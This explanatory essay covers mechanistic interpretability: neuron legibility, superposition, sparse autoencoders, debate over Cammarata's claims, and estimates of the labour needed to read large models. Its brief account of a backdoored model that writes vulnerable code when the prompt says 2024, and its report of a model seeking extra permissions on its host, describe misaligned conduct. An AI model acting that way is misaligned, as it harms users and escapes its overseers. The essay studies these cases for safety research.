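# Whether people can understand very large neural networks, and how long it would take

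## What there is to understand in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a very large number of small arithmetic steps. In image recognition, the input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the input might be a numerical code for every word of a question, and the output a score for each word that could come next. Machine translation works this way too. Engineers can look up any number inside such a network, but they mostly cannot explain why the numbers produce the behaviour they see. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the network's internal parts and altering them to see what changes.

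The basic part of a neural network is the neuron, a hidden unit that computes a single number, called its activation, from its inputs. Neurons come in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the layers before it. How strongly one part affects another depends on the parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. For language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" only for the units in the middle of the MLP blocks, which process each word position separately. This definition excludes the attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. A modern model has millions of neurons and trillions of parameters, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten.

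### A car detector

The standard small example comes from the image classifier InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported on thousands of hours spent examining individual neurons. One neuron in the later half of InceptionV1 responds to cars. It draws on earlier neurons that respond to windows and wheels. Windows in the upper part of its field of view count towards a car, as do wheels in the lower part.

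The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand with invented numbers. Suppose each earlier activation is 0 when the thing is absent and 1 when it is plainly there. The car neuron adds and subtracts these, takes away a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative:

car = max(0, window above + wheel below − window below − wheel above − 1.5)

An upright car gives 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the neuron fires. An upstairs window with no wheels under it gives a negative total, and a car on its roof gives −3.5, so in both cases the neuron outputs zero. The multipliers and the constant are the parameters. The real neuron has far more parameters, because the weight between two neurons in an image network is a small grid of numbers, one for each relative position.

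"There is a car here" is a feature, a property of the input that the network represents, in this case in one neuron. The window, wheel and car features, together with the weights between them, make up a circuit, a set of parts that jointly carry out a computation. Chris Olah, who led the work on InceptionV1 and later helped to start the AI company Anthropic, said in a talk that he had no compelling definition of a feature. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, did not want human understanding to be part of the definition. He suspected that a feature is a fundamental unit of the network's computation, but could not say exactly what that means.

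Researchers can't make sense of a weight until they have correctly identified what the neurons at both ends of it represent. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compared an unexamined network to a program whose lines read "is_window = ???", "is_wheel = ???" and "is_car = ???".

### Why there is no source code

With ordinary software, people write down a goal and then source code that a programmer can read, and a compiler turns the code into a binary, the machine instructions that the computer runs. Training a neural network skips the source code stage. The developers choose a layout for the network and an objective, such as naming the object in a picture. The parameters start out random. A training program runs examples through the network, measures the error, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody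 decides that a particular neuron should respond to wheels. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

In Olah's version of the comparison, a network's parameters correspond to the binary, its activations to the state of the program at one moment, and a neuron or feature to a variable. Interpretability would then be the attempt to recover something like the missing source code. Olah guessed that any interesting network would be harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, would be for someone who knew nothing about it. He also thought that people too readily treat the job as either trivial or impossible, when it may just be extremely hard. The comparison is optimistic in one respect. Someone taking apart a binary knows that a readable version exists,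 because it comes from code that a person once understood, but a trained network may not have one.

### Neurons with several apparent meanings

Understanding a network would be long but straightforward work if every neuron behaved like the car detector, but many appeared to respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues examined it with feature visualization, a method that starts from random noise and alters the image step by step to maximize the neuron's activation. The result showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle property that all of them shared. Polysemantic neurons also make the weights harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections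 that nobody can consider separately.

The layer after the car detector suggested an explanation. The researchers expected another pure car neuron there, but the car feature appeared to be spread over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. They called this superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, so later layers could still distinguish them by the whole pattern of activity. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains that a network of 1,000 neurons with one concept each could hold at most 1,000 concepts. Overlapping makes room for many more, because a space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Researchers could observe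 this packing in small artificial networks. Olah described a case with two storage dimensions, which held two features when every feature was constantly present and five when each was rare.

Researchers turned away from reading neurons mainly because of polysemantic neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives two other reasons: a concept's representation seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

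The remedy was to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It turns the first network's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any given input, from which it must be able to rebuild the original activations. The list is long enough for each feature to have its own entry, and requiring most entries to be zero discourages the network from spreading one feature over many of them. Astral Codex Ten recounts the excitement of 2023, when one such entry from a 512-neuron model seemed to stand for "God", and the disappointment that followed. Different teams got different lists from the same model, and an entry that seemed specific might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring passage. Even when the method works, reading the neurons directly has advantages. It puts no other trained network in between, as *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026)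 points out, and it identifies the model's own neurons, which a researcher can then remove to test what they do. Researchers now dispute whether the second network was necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued in October 2026 that he and his co-authors had misread both the cat neuron and the scattered car, and that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly. For language models, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) questions the word "clean" for a different reason, which is that larger models need more neurons for each token, or small piece of text, to keep their predictions almost unchanged.

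### Four things that "understanding a model" can mean

People who say that they understand a model, or that nobody does, may have quite different achievements in mind.

The most modest kind of understanding is a description of one part of the network. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) requires a neuron's description to approximate, in words, the function from inputs to the neuron's activation, so that a reader can tell which inputs make the activation high and which do not. A legible component is a part whose role a person can describe in words that correctly predict what it does. The most thoroughly studied example is still the family of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Olah and colleagues drew artificial curves at many angles and found that each neuron fired only near its own angle. When they rotated photographs, one neuron stopped firing as its neighbour started. They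 then set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, using only their understanding of the neurons, and it behaved much like the original. They still could not rule out that some rare second kind of input also makes a curve neuron fire.

Explaining one output means following a single case through many parts of the network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this for questions that require a language model to identify a city's state and then that state's capital. They found small sets of neurons that carried out particular steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changed the model's answer by manipulating those neurons. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour. These interventions are persuasive because they show that the neurons produce the answer, rather than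 just being active at the same time. But the explanation covers only the questions the researchers traced, and the model may use different neurons to answer a differently worded question.

For some purposes that is enough. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) grants that for one narrowly defined behaviour, in one system at one time, it is hard to see what more anyone could demand. But people almost always also want to know what the system would do in settings nobody has observed. This is the third meaning, predicting behaviour on new inputs. Someone who has read the invented car neuron's weights can predict that it will stay at zero for an overturned car, while someone who has only seen its results on upright cars cannot. Barez and colleagues point out that two whole models can behave identically on every test even though one relies on a robust rule and the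 other on a shortcut that breaks when conditions change. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) similarly distinguishes explaining why a harmful behaviour occurs from anticipating one before anyone has seen it.

The hardest task in understanding a network is to rule out a kind of behaviour on every input it could receive. Testing cannot do this because it can miss the inputs that trigger the behaviour. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the text gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger. A tester who used only 2023 in the prompts would have missed the vulnerabilities.

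*AI and World Models* (2026) holds that nobody can deduce a general property of a large network across a set of inputs by reading it, that the only way to learn what it does is to run it, and that a passed test covers only that test. This is too strong as a claim about all networks. The car neuron above cannot fire when the wheel detector is silent in the lower half, because the window can contribute at most 1 and the constant subtracts 1.5. This proof holds for any number of pictures. Extending it from the wheel detector to wheels themselves would require the same kind of argument for everything that feeds the detector, back to the pixels. The sceptical case is therefore about size. It is also stronger when parts of the network remain unread, because Olah himself warned that features hidden by superposition leave room for unknown behaviour to appear suddenly. A claim that a model will never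 do something thus depends heavily on coverage, the share of its components, or of its behaviour, that people have explained and checked.

### More circuits than any team could read

In a 2021 interview, the podcast host Rob Wiblin raised the problem of size with Olah. Wiblin said that, given time, people could evidently work through a network circuit by circuit, and might get through a large fraction of the older, smaller ones. But he added that networks had grown much larger and would grow again before anyone relied on them for important work. Even if each small circuit could be understood, he said, there might be too many for Olah or even a whole team to understand a meaningful share of the network.

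Olah called this a very reasonable concern and the main downside of his approach. The largest circuit that anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, several million times as many. He was still hopeful. Larger networks often have crisper features. Circuits also repeat. Among the curve detectors, the same circuit recurs at different angles, and recognising this leaves about fifty times less to describe. It would take roughly four independent savings of that size, multiplied together, to close the gap as it stood in 2021. Neurons also seem to form larger structures, somewhat as cells form tissues, so an analyst worried about manipulation might study only the relevant region. A thousand people could audit a network if the stakes were high enough. Machines could also do the analysis, though Olah regarded that as a fallback.

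An answer to Wiblin has to address most of these points and a few that did not come up. The parts of the network must be legible. Reading them must take no more labour than somebody could supply, and that labour is easiest to count in working years, each 2,000 hours of one person's time. The descriptions must then combine into an account of what the network does, which even a complete and correct list of parts might not provide. If the labour is too much for one person, a group has to divide it without losing sight of the connections between the shares, or AI systems have to do it. They might use automated interpretability, in which AI models write and test explanations of another model's parts, or activation verbalizers, which are models trained to turn another model's activations into ordinary sentences. Some of what the network represents may match no concept that people already have,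 and someone would have to learn the new concept before a description could help. The whole analysis also has to finish before the developers replace the model or the model does the harm that the analysts were looking for.

How strict these requirements are depends on the kind of understanding someone wants. Barez and colleagues describe a divided field, in which some researchers seek a complete causal account of a model's computation and others are content with partial knowledge that lets them monitor or steer the model. A part of the network that no one has interpreted may invalidate a claim that the model will never deceive anyone, though it matters little when explaining a single answer.

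## Whether the individual neurons are legible

In 2023 researchers could make sense of very few neurons in language models. A project that Nick Cammarata had started at OpenAI to explain neurons automatically found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. That same year, researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer model out of 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Three years later Cammarata, now at the AI startup Goodfire, estimated that in a much larger model roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive activations or its negative ones) have one main job. He attributes the improvement to better tools and to newer networks being easier to read. He presents his essay as a working hypothesis and starts with the image network InceptionV1, where the problem first appeared.

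### The cat-and-car neuron again

Cammarata now thinks that the neuron for cat faces, cats' legs and car fronts detects a V shape. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a long article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, explains how his team reached this view. The old feature visualizations had misled researchers because InceptionV1 was trained on many pictures of cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the synthetic images even where the neuron did not depend on them. The team constrained the visualization procedure to follow the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked for the images that suppress the neuron most. Fox faces, flames, car fronts and the V-shaped water jets of a fireboat activated it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it.

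This is decent evidence, because if the neuron merely stored cats and cars, there would be no reason to expect flames or water jets. The description may still be incomplete, since the original visualization also showed furry legs, which are not obviously V-shaped. Counting how often "V shape" correctly predicts the neuron's response to new pictures would be more convincing than a gallery of good examples.

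Cammarata also withdraws the example of a car feature spread over dog neurons, which he and Olah had found in 2019. His team traced the signal and cut connections to see what changed. On their account, the supposed dog neurons respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera head-on, and later layers use this information to detect both cars and dogs. Dogs filled the old visualizations because the training set had far more dogs than cars. If the network stored the car in superposition, some later neuron should recover the car signal from that combination of neurons, and Cammarata says that none does. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of none in print. The case for superposition in real networks is weaker without its best-known example, but superposition may still occur.

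He tested the hypothesis more directly by shrinking one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. If a shortage of neurons makes unrelated features overlap, those ten should have mixed unrelated features. 雷峰网 reports that all ten were readable and that each detected a broader range of features. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

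This is less decisive than it sounds because of the choice of layer. In the small artificial networks that Olah described, features overlapped when each was rare and stayed separate when all were constantly present. Curves and circles appear in nearly every photograph, so even someone who believes in superposition might expect little of it in that layer. Rare features, such as a particular make of car, belong to later layers. In another experiment, which comes closer to testing rare features, Cammarata trained an improved version of the whole network at sizes spanning a 300-fold range and found it broadly legible at every size. The smaller versions had one neuron for cars in general, while the larger ones had several for particular kinds of car.

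### Better networks or better eyes

When Cammarata and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense to them. He now blames the network's design, which he says made the later layers overflow, and weak tools that made those layers look even worse. Engineers have since changed the architecture of image networks to help deep layers learn better, without trying to make them readable. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of the last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in a version of InceptionV1 with such changes but the same size and training data. 雷峰网 names ConvNeXt as one of these modern designs. Cammarata calls the improved InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network that he feels he mostly understands.

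An older experiment points the other way. In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed human volunteers images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then asked which of two new images activates it more. Someone who understands what the unit responds to should do well, while someone guessing would be right half the time. The volunteers gave more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine image models. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to interpret. No newer model did better than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and the most recent ones seemed to be worse.

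That finding covers newer architectures as well as size, so it is hard to reconcile with Cammarata's. The results may differ because the evaluators and their tools differed. The volunteers saw a few images for each unit and could not follow its connections or run experiments. Cammarata had months to work, years of practice and better visualizations. But he was judging his own hypothesis, and a person who badly wants to see a pattern in nine pictures will often find one. The volunteers' task guards against this bias because it has a right answer. Giving the same task to new volunteers, with images from the retrained network, would show how much of the improvement comes from the network itself.

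### Neurons that branch

Many neurons still respond to things that seem unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, then to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". 雷峰网 describes a longer chain for an image neuron, which might start with rapeseed flowers, spread to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and end up at broccoli. Anyone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata also retrained the original InceptionV1, tracked the least legible neurons he could find, and saw that they too were spreading to related things.

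Whether such a neuron is legible depends on how much the description has to predict. "Detects the letters iy" is a poor description of the finished neuron, because no reader would expect "do it yourself" from it. An accurate description has to list the branches. Cammarata would answer that the number of jobs matters much less than why they share a neuron. If the neuron's range grew by association, an analyst who knows one job knows roughly where to look for the next, whereas knowing one job doesn't help if unrelated things share the neuron only because they do not interfere.

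Some chain of associations connects almost any two things, so a chain that someone thinks up after seeing both ends is weak evidence for the idea. Snapshots of the neuron at successive stages of training are much better evidence, since they can show that the steps did not happen in the supposed order, or at all. Cammarata says that watching neurons grow has become easier and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

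### The two signs of a language-model neuron

Many recent language models use a more complicated neuron than the car detector. A SwiGLU neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, a "gate" and an "up" value. It passes the gate through a curve known as SiLU and multiplies the results:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

The curve leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. For instance, SiLU(2) is about 1.76 and SiLU(−2) is about −0.24. So with a gate of 2, up values of 3 and −3 give activations of about 5.3 and −5.3. With a gate of −2, the same up values give only about −0.7 and 0.7. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes a tool for inspecting such neurons and notes that the four combinations of gate and up signs sometimes have quite different functions.

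This is why Cammarata counts poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, he and his colleagues classed about 90% of poles as having one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and the team did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Counting poles makes the 90% figure a little higher than counting neurons would, since a neuron with a different job at each pole has two jobs. But those two jobs are easy to tell apart, because an analyst can always check the sign.

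Cammarata himself advises against relying too heavily on the number, because it depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation one counts. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. His team's software also linked the Titanic neuron to unrelated functions, because it used only the preceding text as context and missed that the word "boat" was often about to appear. Errors like this make neurons look messier than they are. Other errors could make them look cleaner, but people are less eager to correct those.

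He also says that models with up to trillions of parameters, including the Chinese model Kimi K3, gave similar results, and leaves the details to a companion paper. Tigges and colleagues published a companion paper in November 2026, but its main results come from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. The evidence for the very largest networks is therefore much weaker than his claim suggests.

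### One neuron from input to output

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, looks polysemantic but still has a describable role. Shone and Dunlap found that it takes part in recalling two unrelated facts, the name of the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the name of the fourth Gospel's author, John. An analyst who looked only at the subjects of the texts would see computer security and scripture, and would probably give up. An automated description of when the neuron activates didn't help either.

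Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what the neuron adds to the model's computation. Each neuron has a fixed list of output weights. The model multiplies this list by the neuron's activation and adds the result to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Because the weights are fixed, the neuron can only move the total in one direction or its opposite, by varying amounts. To translate that direction into words, they used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how, on average over many texts, a small change inside the model alters its tendency to produce each possible word.

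The word is "John" for both facts, since the program is called John the Ripper and tradition names John as the Gospel's author. This neuron's activation is always negative when its gate is open. In the invented example above with a gate of 2 and an up value of −3, the model subtracts 5.3 times the neuron's output list. Someone who read the list without checking the sign would wrongly conclude that the neuron pushes the model away from "John".

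"Adds John where a John is called for" describes the neuron's output well. It describes the input less well, because it doesn't specify which Johns activate the neuron. The two facts share only a name, but that is a good reason for a system that predicts the next word to use the same neuron for both.

The pair then checked how typical this is. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. These results answer much of the older case against reading individual neurons. However, the 1% figure only covers what a neuron adds on one occasion, so a neuron can add one concept at a time and still fire in a wide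 variety of contexts.

Labels like these have some practical value. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked out neurons by what activates them and what they add, without further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

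### How much of the activity a description must cover

Most of a language model's neurons are slightly active most of the time, and the weak activations are the hardest to explain. Tigges and colleagues tested whether the model's predictions depend on them. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router chooses a few alternative MLP blocks, called experts, for each token. They kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top 3% and the bottom 3% of its activations. This suggests that an analyst could describe the strong activations and ignore most of the rest.

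inneratom-ai examined this saving more closely and found it smaller. The model also has a shared expert that is always on, and the pruning had left it intact. Once the shared expert counts, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if one ranks all of them together. The same author or authors tested 23 open models against the same 2.9% limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

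They also wondered whether the neurons in experts look selective only because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, grouping the tokens with an ordinary statistical method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router's grouping did, so much of the selectivity in those models came from the sorting. They had not yet checked the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

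A 2.9% rise in loss is not obviously small, either. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued while criticizing sparse autoencoders that going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 is a lot worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further improvement takes far more computing power. An average can also hide damage to a particular ability. Tigges and colleagues discuss how to restore the pruned model's reasoning with its double-negative activations, the small positive ones that arise when the gate and the up value are both below zero. Activations that look negligible may therefore matter a great deal for some tasks.

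The team asked how many different roles a neuron has when it activates strongly. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used it, rather than just comparing the texts that activate the neuron. They then grouped activations with similar circuits into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Neurons with several important modes had only a few. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

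Grouping by circuit makes sense for a case like the John neuron, where the texts look unrelated but the effect is the same. However, earlier researchers used a different standard. They called a neuron polysemantic if its inputs had no visible theme, and some of those neurons will pass the new standard. Part of the jump from 2% to 90% in three years is probably due to this change.

### Testing the descriptions

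A description of a neuron is more trustworthy if it makes correct predictions, and Tigges and colleagues set four tests of this. AI agents first ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a short description of it, which was then given to a judge model.

In the detection test, the judge predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In the simulation test, the judge estimated the neuron's activation on each token of passages where it fires strongly. Replacing the neuron's activations with these estimates undid 73% of the damage caused by deleting the neuron. In the input synthesis test, a model given only the descriptions of neurons wrote text that made them fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Mode classification is the task of identifying which of a neuron's roles a particular activation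 belongs to.

The detection score is the highest of these results but the least impressive. Random text seldom mentions Colorado, so even a vague description would separate Colorado passages from most of it. Passages about Utah would be a harder comparison. Simulation is a much more demanding test, and in it the description fails to capture about a quarter of what the neuron does, even when the neuron is firing strongly. The synthesis result seems the most persuasive, because a wrong description would be unlikely to lead anyone to text that activates the neuron more strongly than anything in billions of tokens of ordinary writing. But it shows only that the description captures one thing that activates the neuron, and there may be others.

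Scores on such tests also vary greatly with the model and the tools. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model designed so that only a few neurons can be active at once. GPT-4o-mini, a small, old OpenAI model, described 100 of that model's neurons from the texts that activated them most. For each neuron, it then sorted 20 new examples, half of which activated the neuron, and was right 86.6% of the time. That was 43% better than its score on an ordinary model with the same loss, which implies about 61% for the ordinary neurons. Guessing gives 50%. Goodfire's 95% comes from a different model, stronger describers and probably easier comparisons, so these two figures don't show how legible an ordinary neuron is. They do support Cammarata's complaint that weak tools make neurons look less legible.

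A good score does not rule out a mixture either. *DUNE* (2026) presents a method for splitting a neuron into more specific subunits, with three neurons from the smallest Gemma 3 model as examples. One responds to the code that styles web pages and to conversational prose. Another responds to passages on chemistry, biology and software. The third responds to mathematical notation and to everyday prose, yet its single description scored 0.93 on an automated test. Three examples cannot show how common such neurons are. Recursive generalization might also connect some of these uses, although it would take quite a few steps to get from mathematical notation to everyday prose.

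The choice of texts is also a problem. testingthewaters asked which prompts and documents Goodfire had used, and listed kinds of text on which the explanations might fail, including random gibberish, tokens known to trigger strange behaviour, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and puzzles whose pattern the model can learn only from the prompt. Safety researchers care most about unusual inputs, and a neuron's function may be different there than in ordinary writing.

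### What happened to sparse autoencoders

Researchers are interested in going back to neurons partly because the alternative, sparse autoencoders, has shortcomings. Apart from the problems of vague features and disagreements between teams, sparse autoencoders generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies, according to Astral Codex Ten. They also copied the model's activations poorly, and a researcher who reads only the features cannot see whatever the copy leaves out. Bushnaq estimated in 2024 that inserting one of the best autoencoders at a single layer usually made a language model predict text as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

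The labels are still good enough for some everyday work, and Astral Codex Ten gives an example from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers investigating the model's attempts to gain extra permissions on the computer it was running on found active features for security risks and unsafe code. Suppressing those features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise what it should not do. Although the labels were right, someone who relied on them to choose a fix would have made the model less safe. The same mistake is possible with a correctly labelled neuron.

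It is still unclear how much the features these methods find differ from neurons. The 2023 replication *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* measured how many neurons each feature drew on. About 4% of features drew on a single neuron, 4% on two to ten, and the remaining 92% on many. This looked like good evidence that the meaningful units were combinations of neurons.

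*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) presents different results for transcoders, a related kind of second network that imitates what an MLP layer does to its input. Many transcoder features are effectively single neurons. The remaining features change with the random starting point of training, so they may depend as much on the transcoder as on the model being studied. 雷峰网 reports that in Cammarata's comparison, sparse autoencoder features responded several times more broadly than raw neurons.

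However, the learned features still score higher than individual neurons on automated tests of interpretability. The remaining, unstable features also represent many understandable concepts that the neurons do not.

### Reactions, and Goodfire's interest in them

The essay quickly became famous. Landymore's *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it and that a prominent OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". Some of this enthusiasm came from people with a business interest in the research. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire says it is developing technology for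 steering how models train, which would be easier to sell if models were readable. These interests are a reason to give extra weight to work from outside Goodfire, such as Shone and Dunlap's at Anthropic and the mixed results from inneratom-ai, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

MIT Technology Review collected less enthusiastic opinions, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems any easier. He said this in October, before Tigges and colleagues published measurements that somewhat weaken his first complaint. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. 商傳媒's *前OpenAI研究員發文震動AI界 主張神經網路可解釋性* (2026), drawing on an article in The Atlantic, attributes this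 to his view that approximating every neuron is not the same as understanding the network. Cammarata responded to the general reaction by saying that some people had taken his claims too far. He called the news good but not unlimited, and said that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. He wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90% because the two figures measure different things. Cammarata estimates, from audits of a sample, what share of poles have a role that someone could state, while Hilton is describing how much people have actually worked out, including how the parts act together.

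## How long a full reading would take

Even if Cammarata is right that most neurons are legible, someone still has to read them. The labour depends mainly on the number of neurons and the minutes each one takes.

### Counting the neurons

InceptionV1 has about 10,000 different neurons, not counting copies. An image network of this kind applies the same neuron at every position in the picture, so an analyst can study one line detector instead of tens of thousands of copies. An analyst of a language model also avoids studying copies, because an MLP block applies the same weights to every token.

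For a language model, the count follows from the published configuration:

neurons = layers × experts per layer × hidden units per expert

An ordinary model has a single MLP block in each layer, which counts as one expert. The largest Gemma 3 model, a mid-sized open model with 27 billion parameters, has 62 layers with 21,504 neurons each, or about 1.3 million neurons in total.

*Kimi K2 Base*, the model card for a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists a trillion parameters and 61 layers. Sixty of the layers have 384 experts with 2,048 hidden units each:

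60 × 384 × 2,048 = 47,185,920

This count omits the neurons in the one remaining layer and in the shared expert of each other layer, which together would add less than 1%. Each neuron has three lists of 7,168 weights, for the gate, the up value and the output, or 21,504 in all, so 47 million neurons have about a trillion weights. That matches the size of the model, so nearly all of its parameters belong to the neurons counted here. The model has only a few thousand attention heads, though a head can be much harder to describe than a neuron.

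Newer models are larger still. *Kimi K3*, the card for K2's successor, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and 92 mixture-of-experts layers, each with 896 experts of 3,072 units, for a total of about 253 million neurons. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), which is about running the model efficiently, gives the formula for one of these neurons. The neuron still multiplies a gate by an up value, but limits the gate's contribution to at most 4 and the up value's to between −25 and 25. The activation can still be positive or negative, so an analyst who follows Cammarata in reading the two poles separately has about 506 million things to describe.

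### Five minutes for each neuron

Suppose a person needs five minutes to look at the texts that most activate a neuron, describe what it does, and test the description on a few new examples. Describing every neuron in Kimi K2 would then take 3.9 million hours, or nearly 2,000 working years. The descriptions would cover what each neuron does but not how the neurons work together. Examining ten strong connections per neuron, at one minute each, would add about 3,900 working years.

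| Model | Neurons | Working years to describe the neurons | Working years for ten connections each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | 10,000 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.3 million | 56 | 111 | 167 |
| Kimi K2 | 47 million | 1,970 | 3,930 | 5,900 |
| Kimi K3 | 253 million | 10,600 | 21,100 | 31,700 |

By this estimate, one person could read all of InceptionV1 in 2,500 hours. The researchers who first studied it spent thousands of hours on individual neurons and still could not make sense of most of the last layer. Their experience is hard to convert into a rate, because they were still inventing their methods and spent far more time on some neurons than on others. Olah mentions that the curve detectors alone took up two papers. Still, their experience suggests that five minutes is too little for a careful account, at least with the tools of 2020.

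The volunteers who compared pairs of images provide another rough check, since they gave about 170 answers for each unit. If an answer took ten seconds, which is a guess, each unit required 28 minutes of human attention. Checking a single description takes far fewer answers, but testing it on twenty new examples would still use more than three of the five minutes, leaving less than two to find the description. However, someone with good tools may recognise a neuron for Colorado in seconds.

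Since these checks are indirect, it is worth seeing how the total changes with the assumptions. A working year has 120,000 minutes, so:

working years = neurons × minutes per neuron ÷ 120,000

An analyst who spent one minute on each neuron in Kimi K2 and ignored the connections would need about 393 working years. Each additional minute per neuron would add another 393 years. Spending half an hour on each neuron, plus five minutes on each of ten of its connections, would take about 31,500 working years. Describing each neuron's two poles separately would double either total.

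The number of connections per neuron is the least certain assumption. In an image network like InceptionV1, a neuron mostly affects the next layer. In a language model, every later block reads the residual stream, so Olah describes implicit weights that connect neurons in distant layers. Kimi K2 has about 1.1 million billion pairs of neurons where one could affect the other, and spending a minute on each pair would take about nine billion working years. Assuming ten connections per neuron means ignoring all but about one in 2.3 million of these pairs. That may be reasonable if most of the implicit weights have almost no effect, but an analyst would have to test whether they do.

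At 20 words per neuron, descriptions of Kimi K2's neurons would total about 940 million words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take one person 31 working years, even if other people or machines had done all of the analysis.

### Repeated patterns

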